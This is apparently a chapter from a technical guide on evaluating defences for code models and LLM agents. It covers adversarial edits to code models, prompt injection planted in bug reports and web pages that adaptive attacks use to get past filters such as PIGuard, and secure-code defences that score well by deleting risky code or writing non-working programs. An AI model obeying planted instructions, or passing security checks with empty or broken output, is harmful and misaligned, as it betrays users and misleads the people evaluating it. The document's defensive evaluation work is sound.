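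Testing against a larger threat model requires a search, and the test should include attacks stronger than those used in training. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test of this kind. The models predicted a function's name from its body, and the attacker could use eight kinds of edit, such as renaming a variable, adding dead code or a print statement, and wrapping the function in an error handler.

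They trained the models to do well against the worst edit that an attacker could find:

choose the weights w that minimise the average over programs x of max L(w, q(x), y), where q ranges over all permitted sequences of k edits

Here y is the correct name, and L is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. (The earlier formula for Srikant and colleagues' attack used the opposite convention.) Trying sequences of edits during training takes a lot of computation, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained with k = 1. They prepared copies of each program, each with one edit and a blank for the new name or word, then used the gradient to fill in the blank.

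They then attacked the trained models afresh, with one edit and with five. There are 8^5 = 32,768 possible sequences of five edits, so they tried only a random sample. The table gives F1 scores for one type of model on one of the two Java datasets:

| Training | No edits | One edit | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| Against one edit | 37.8 | 32.8 | 29.7 |

With five edits, the ordinary model lost 22.5 points and the defended one lost 8.1. This is better evidence than a replay, because the attack used the defended model's own gradients and had a larger budget than the attacks in training. The result also passes a basic check, since five edits damaged both models more than one edit did.

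Another model, trained on the same kinds of edit but with the blanks filled at random, scored 30.1 against one edit chosen with the gradient. Training on randomly filled edits therefore accounts for 12.9 of the 15.6 points gained, and choosing the most harmful words during training added the other 2.7.

The benefit was smaller for code2seq, a model that reads paths through a program's structure instead of its text. Against one edit, the average gain over four datasets was about 6 points for code2seq and 14 for the text-based model. On one Python dataset, code2seq's score under attack rose only from 21.0 to 23.8. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that one edit can change many of the paths that code2seq reads, which would make the model harder to protect.

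The attack might still be too weak. It fills each blank after a single gradient step, and training used the same method. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that a model can learn to defeat single-step attacks by giving misleading gradients, without becoming robust to better attacks. On ordinary models, choosing words by gradient did more harm than choosing them at random. For example, the error-handler edit lowered one model's score by 9.4 points with the gradient and 2.5 without it. Repeating this comparison for each edit on the defended models would help to rule out misleading gradients. A search that took several steps, or tested each candidate word directly, would be a stronger attack. The defended model's true score against five edits is therefore at most 29.7.

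### Instructions hidden in text that agents read

The same problem affects defences against instructions that outsiders plant in bug reports, web pages and other text that agents read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2025 study of 12 defences by Nasr and colleagues. Reported attack success rates for most of them had been near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

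Most of those defences tried to detect planted instructions or make the model ignore them. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which instead limits the actions an agent may take. A language model writes rules for each task, and an ordinary program checks every action against them. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle.

They used a small agent based on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and ran the whole test three times. The average success rates were:

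| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack tried to persuade the rule-writing model to permit the harmful action, but it did worse overall than the standard attack. This suggests the adaptive attack was weak, because an attacker who knows about the defence can always use the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the planted instruction also made it less persuasive to the agent. They say their low figure "may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense".

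Choosing the more successful attack for each group of tasks gives an average success rate of 4.8%, higher than either attack alone. Choosing it for each individual task could raise the average further. The office tasks also lower every average, because the agent ignored the planted instructions in those tasks even without a defence. Progent clearly stopped most of the standard attacks, but the test gives little information about how it would perform against a skilled attacker.

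AutoDojo uses a stronger adaptive attack. Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite the planted text over six rounds, with feedback only on how often each version worked. They tested ten defences. The table gives results for some of them on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, with 389 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
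| None | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

(The 58.6% is calculated from the published results for different types of task.) PIGuard and ProtectAI remove sentences that look like planted instructions, DataFilter uses a language model to do a similar job, and DRIFT checks the agent's actions against a plan.

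PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, an apparent gain of nearly 59 points. Under the adaptive attack the gain was about 31 points, so PIGuard still offers some protection, but only about half as much as measured with the fixed attacks.

Without a defence, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. Ma and colleagues required the adaptive attack to produce text that differed from all its starting examples, so it couldn't reuse a fixed attack that already worked well. Real attackers have no such restriction, so the 31-point figure uses the higher score in each row.

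Two further experiments on PIGuard suggest that 28.0% is too low an estimate of how often attacks can succeed. The success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve, and on travel tasks most of the improvement came after the sixth round. When the attacking model was also given PIGuard's scores and the reasons its attempts had failed, the success rate fell to 23.4%. The extra information can't have made PIGuard safer, because an attacker could ignore it. The model concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote text that was less likely to influence the agent. Narisetty and colleagues suspected the same problem in their own attack.

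Systems that restrict an agent's actions generally held up better than filters. AutoDojo's success rate against Progent was 7.7%, which is higher than Narisetty and colleagues found but still low. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model by late 2026. On the newer DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defence. With PIGuard added, the fixed attack never succeeded, but the adaptive attack succeeded 8.2% of the time. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time, so almost any defence would look excellent in that test.

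Ma and colleagues also tested agents on GitHub tasks, which were the closest in their study to everyday coding work. When the user's request spelled out what to do, no attack succeeded more than 25.4% of the time under any defence. When the user told the agent to do whatever some outside text asked for, the highest success rate was 77.8%. There were only five such requests, but the difference matters for coding agents because users often ask them to fix whatever a bug report describes. A tester should include both types of request and report the results separately.

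The number of attempts can matter as much as the attack. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Planted instructions succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The lower measured rate of 63.0% suggests that some targets were much harder to attack than others.

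A comparison of two agents should give the attacker the same number of attempts against each, and report the success rate after several numbers of attempts. Which number matters most depends on the threat model. Someone who can file a hundred bug reports on a public project has a hundred attempts, and may need only one to succeed.

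## Checking that the defended model still produces working code

An attack can also fail because the defended model no longer produces working code, and some well-known defences owe part of their scores to this. The problem is easiest to see in secure code generation, where a defence is meant to stop a model from writing programs with security flaws. Researchers usually score these defences with a static analyser, which searches code for known insecure patterns without running it and so finds no flaws in an empty function.

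*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes a defended model that, when asked to complete a web page that pings an address, wrote only comments, which contain no vulnerabilities. Other defended models delete the risky step, write a program that crashes, or give no answer, as GPT-3.5 often did in the summarisation study when it was allowed to say "I don't know". *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tests six recent coding agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An attempt that implements nothing passes every security test, so the benchmark's headline score counts only attempts that pass both the security and functional tests.

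### Scoring security and function on the same output

Many studies have measured security on one set of tasks and function on another, such as HumanEval. Two good scores from different tasks don't show that any single program is both secure and working. Here are invented results for 100 programs from a defended model:

| | Works | Does not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated secure | 35 | 45 | 80 |
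| Rated insecure | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If 80% of the defended model's programs are secure and 50% work, the share that are both secure and working could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. Here it is 35%, so more than half of the secure programs don't work. Suppose that 55% of the undefended model's programs are secure, 65% work and 36% are both. The defence seems to add 25 points of security, but its users get one fewer secure, working program in every 100.

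Fu and colleagues measure this with secure-pass@k, a version of pass@k that counts a program as correct only if it passes both the unit tests and the security check. They also report the share of working programs that are secure, which rises in the example from 55% (36 of 65) to 70% (35 of 50). That share matters to a developer who tests every program and discards the failures, but like relative drop, it can improve while the model solves fewer problems.

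Functional tests alone can miss an increase in security vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on online comments that contained no code. The models' HumanEval scores held steady or improved, but the rate of vulnerabilities in their code rose by 16% with harmless comments and 34% with toxic ones.

### SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, audited three defences of this kind.

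*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which adds a learned prefix to a model without changing its weights. The prefix is a short series of vectors that steers everything the model writes afterwards. He and Vechev trained it on about 1,600 programs from real security fixes. Training makes the secure version of the lines a fix changed more likely than the insecure one, and penalises any departure from the original model's predictions on the other lines. SVEN raised the rate at which a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote secure code from 59.1% to 92.3%. They tested separately whether the code worked, using HumanEval, and scores stayed close to the original model's.

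SafeCoder, from He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, fine-tunes the model on pairs of secure and insecure programs, mixed with ordinary instructions. In one pair, the secure program creates a 2,048-bit encryption key and the insecure one a 1,024-bit key. For each pair, training minimises:

− sum of log P(token) over the secure program − sum of log( 1 − P(token) ) over the insecure program

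Both sums cover only the tokens that differ between the two programs. He and colleagues report that with SafeCoder, models wrote secure code about 90% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points more than without it. They too used separate benchmarks to measure whether the code worked.

*PromSec* (Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that changes the prompt. GPT-3.5 writes a program, and the static analyser Bandit checks it. If Bandit finds a flaw, a second network repairs a graph of the program's structure. GPT-3.5 then writes a prompt that could have produced the repaired program, and the process repeats with that prompt. To check that the programs still worked the same way, Nazzal and colleagues compared program graphs before and after. They also ran 20 programs on random inputs, and all 20 behaved as before.

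### Altered prompts under the original scoring

Tessa and colleagues had GPT-4o write the altered prompts. Some invert security advice, so "validate inputs" becomes "disable input validation", and others replace the instructions with a student's informal question. For SVEN and SafeCoder, they also removed all but one comment, or turned the remaining comment into a question. PromSec repairs existing code, so they gave it code with reassuring comments, comments about the code's flaws, dead code, or sample inputs and outputs.

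They first scored each method as its developers had, with static analysers:

| Rated secure | Original prompts | Inverted advice | Student question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 93.7% | about 81% | about 85% |
| SafeCoder | 89.0% | 80.6% | 86.3% |
| PromSec | 88% | 95% | 90% |

PromSec's score rose under all nine alterations, reaching 98% when the code contained 200 extra lines of unused functions. Tessa and colleagues suggest that harder inputs trigger more rounds of repair. They also suspect that the scoring favours PromSec, because it uses Bandit, the analyser that PromSec is designed to satisfy. Some of the alterations may also have helped, such as the one that inserts a comment like "SQL Injection vulnerability here!", which is useful information for a repair tool.

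### Joint results

For the joint test, Tessa and colleagues used CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks whose unit tests check both function and security. They expected 670 outputs from each method (67 tasks with ten attempts each) and counted missing outputs as failures. The judges were the static analysers CodeQL and Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests. These are the results for prompts without an attack:

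| Share of expected outputs | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Secure and working according to unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Not working | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Missing | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0% |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. That range comes from dividing CodeQL's figures by those from the unit tests. CodeQL doesn't check whether a program works, so the ratio reflects both the flaws it missed and failures it was never designed to find.

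The paper's summary also states that 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs did not work, but those percentages are shares of all expected outputs. When calculated as a share of only the outputs that CodeQL rated secure, the failure rate is higher for SVEN (50% to 69%) and SafeCoder (44% to 57%), and about the same for PromSec (59% to 61%).

In one of PromSec's failures, the program crashed because it called a method that its input did not have. In another, PromSec wrote correct code for creating an encryption key but left out the function the task required, so the tests had nothing to call.

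The third headline figure is that only 3% to 17% of outputs were secure and working under adversarial prompts. It comes from a "consensus" score that is supposed to require approval from all four judges. Such a score can't be higher than any single judge's, yet on ordinary prompts it was 7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5%, above the unit-test figure for every method. For SVEN and SafeCoder it matches GPT-4o's verdicts to within 0.1 points, with and without an attack, so it probably leaves out the unit tests. The unit tests alone give lower figures:

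| Secure and working | Original prompts | Inverted advice | Student question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Under attack, CodeQL still rated more than 99% of PromSec's outputs secure, although 71% to 76% of them did not work.

### Whether any gain survives

The audit's joint results include no undefended model, so they can't show whether the defences helped or did harm. The three methods also ran on different base models, so ranking them against each other would be unfair. The only comparison with an undefended model is for SVEN on ordinary HumanEval problems, where the CodeGen model's pass@1 fell from 14.0% to 11.7% with SVEN and its pass@100 hardly changed (41.6% to 41.0%).

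Other studies provide the missing baselines. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, tested PromSec on 1,140 Python tasks. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (2026) tested security prompts on code that describes computer hardware. Each cell gives the score without and then with the defence:

| Study | Defence and model | Rated secure | Works | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
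| Fu and colleagues | SVEN, CodeGen | 53.7% → 71.9% | 49.9% → 43.0% | 26.1% → 29.1% |
| Fu and colleagues | constrained decoding, CodeGen | 54.1% → 79.1% | 61.4% → 61.1% | 33.8% → 51.3% |
| Dai and colleagues | PromSec, GPT-3.5 | 75.4% → 84.7% | 50.8% → 31.7% | 32.2% → 24.5% |
| Dai and colleagues | PromSec, GPT-4o | 74.8% → 74.5% | 60.4% → 46.2% | 37.7% → 35.6% |
| *Unsaid, Unsafe?* | security prompt, DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 9.6% → 49.2% | 63.3% → 49.4% | 8.0% → 45.1% |

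(For PromSec, the "rated secure" column uses Bandit alone, while "both" requires approval from three analysers.)

SVEN raised the security rate by 18 points but the joint score by only 3, and with 91 prompts that 3-point gain could be chance. Fu and colleagues got a larger gain without any defence by generating CodeGen's output with beam sampling, which develops several partial programs at once. This raised the joint score from 26.1% to 33.8%.

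With GPT-3.5, PromSec reduced the number of tasks that ended with a secure, working program by 88. Dai and colleagues found that SVEN and SafeCoder also lowered the joint score on these tasks. They then read some of the broken programs. The base model DeepSeek-Coder had written working but insecure code for 146 tasks. PromSec turned 63 of these programs into "secure" ones that didn't work, and in 58 of them it had simply removed the risky code. SVEN also removed the risky code in 52 of its 69 such cases.

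But some defences pass the joint test. Constrained decoding, which makes the model include or avoid particular phrases, such as the name of a safe function, added more than 17 points without reducing function. However, people had to write the constraints for each prompt knowing which flaw to expect. The security prompt for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the most recent model in the table, reduced function by 14 points but raised the joint score more than fivefold. A tester who rejected every defence that reduced function would have missed this improvement.

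None of these comparisons uses Tessa and colleagues' altered prompts. To find out whether the three defences help under attack, someone would have to run the undefended base models on the same 670 attempts.

### How far to trust the judges

Static analysers miss many flaws. Dai and colleagues checked a small sample of SVEN's outputs by hand and tabulated 42, of which half were vulnerable:

| Judge | Flaws found, of 21 | False alarms, of 21 |
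|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

Llama flagged every program, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can tell flawed programs from sound ones. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a result for code from GitHub Copilot, where CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of samples and human reviewers found it in 74%.

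Tessa and colleagues recommend counting a program as secure only if every judge approves it. This reduces missed flaws, but a false alarm from any one judge is enough to reject a secure program. With Llama on the panel, every model would score zero. It makes more sense to measure each judge's errors on a sample checked by hand, and leave out any judge that can't tell secure programs from insecure ones.

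Unit tests can be wrong too. One task in the audit asks for a function that decodes a login token and loads it with cPickle, a Python tool that can run harmful code hidden in its input. The test supplies the token in JSON, which cPickle can't read, so a model that follows the prompt fails. Both altered versions of this prompt also leave out the name of the field that holds the token. SVEN guessed the wrong name, and the program stopped with an error. That failure is hardly evidence of weak security, because the prompt no longer contained the information needed to pass. The inverted advice raises another problem, since a model that skips a check when told to is following instructions.

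With scores this low, a few tasks can also decide the result. SafeCoder's 3.0% is 20 programs, which could all come from two tasks. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, addresses this problem by generating tasks to suit the ability of the models under test. Two small models wrote working code for 57% to 72% of its prompts, but only 5% to 10% of the programs were free of Bandit warnings, so a defence has plenty of room to improve security.

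Running the tests on programs whose correct results are already known is a good way to find mistakes in the tests. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* uses a benchmark called CWEval, which has two working reference programs for each task, one insecure and one secure. If both programs get the same results, or the secure one fails, the tester should fix the task before scoring any model.

### Other costs, and comparing defences at equal cost

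A defence may also make a model refuse harmless requests. Even without a defence, CodeLlama with 70 billion parameters wrote code for only 61 of 100 ordinary requests, such as building a login page, in Nazzal and colleagues' tests. A tester can collect requests that mention passwords, encryption or network scans but have a legitimate purpose, and count refusals and empty answers with and without the defence. Missing outputs should have a separate column because they can have different causes. SafeCoder returned nothing for 54% of the expected outputs under the student questions, and some of these may have been early stops, not refusals. Limits enforced outside the model cause a similar problem when they block an action that the task needs.

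Delay and extra model calls are easier to measure. PromSec's full loop averaged 14 calls and 71 seconds per program, while a single call took about 5 seconds. A fair comparison would also give the undefended model 14 attempts and use Bandit to select one that triggers no warnings. If this method matched PromSec's joint score, the repair network would add nothing.

To compare two defences, the tester can plot usefulness on the horizontal axis (the share of ordinary requests that get secure, working code) and robustness on the vertical axis (the same share under attack). A defence with an adjustable setting, such as the threshold of a filter, gives a curve. One without a setting gives a single point. If one defence is higher on both axes, it is better at that cost. Often, though, each defence wins on one axis, as in these invented figures:

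| | Ordinary requests | Attacked requests |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70% | 20% |
| Defence A | 66% | 32% |
| Defence B | 60% | 38% |

B looks stronger under attack, but it lowers usefulness on ordinary requests by 10 points, while A lowers it by only 4. Applying B to a random 40% of requests would match A's usefulness of 66% and give a robustness of 20 + 0.4 × 18, or 27.2%. A is therefore the better choice for anyone who can accept a loss of only 4 points. The 27.2% figure is too high if attackers can retry, because they would soon reach the undefended model.

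The plot should also show the number of model calls and the delay for each point, and include the undefended model given the same number of calls.
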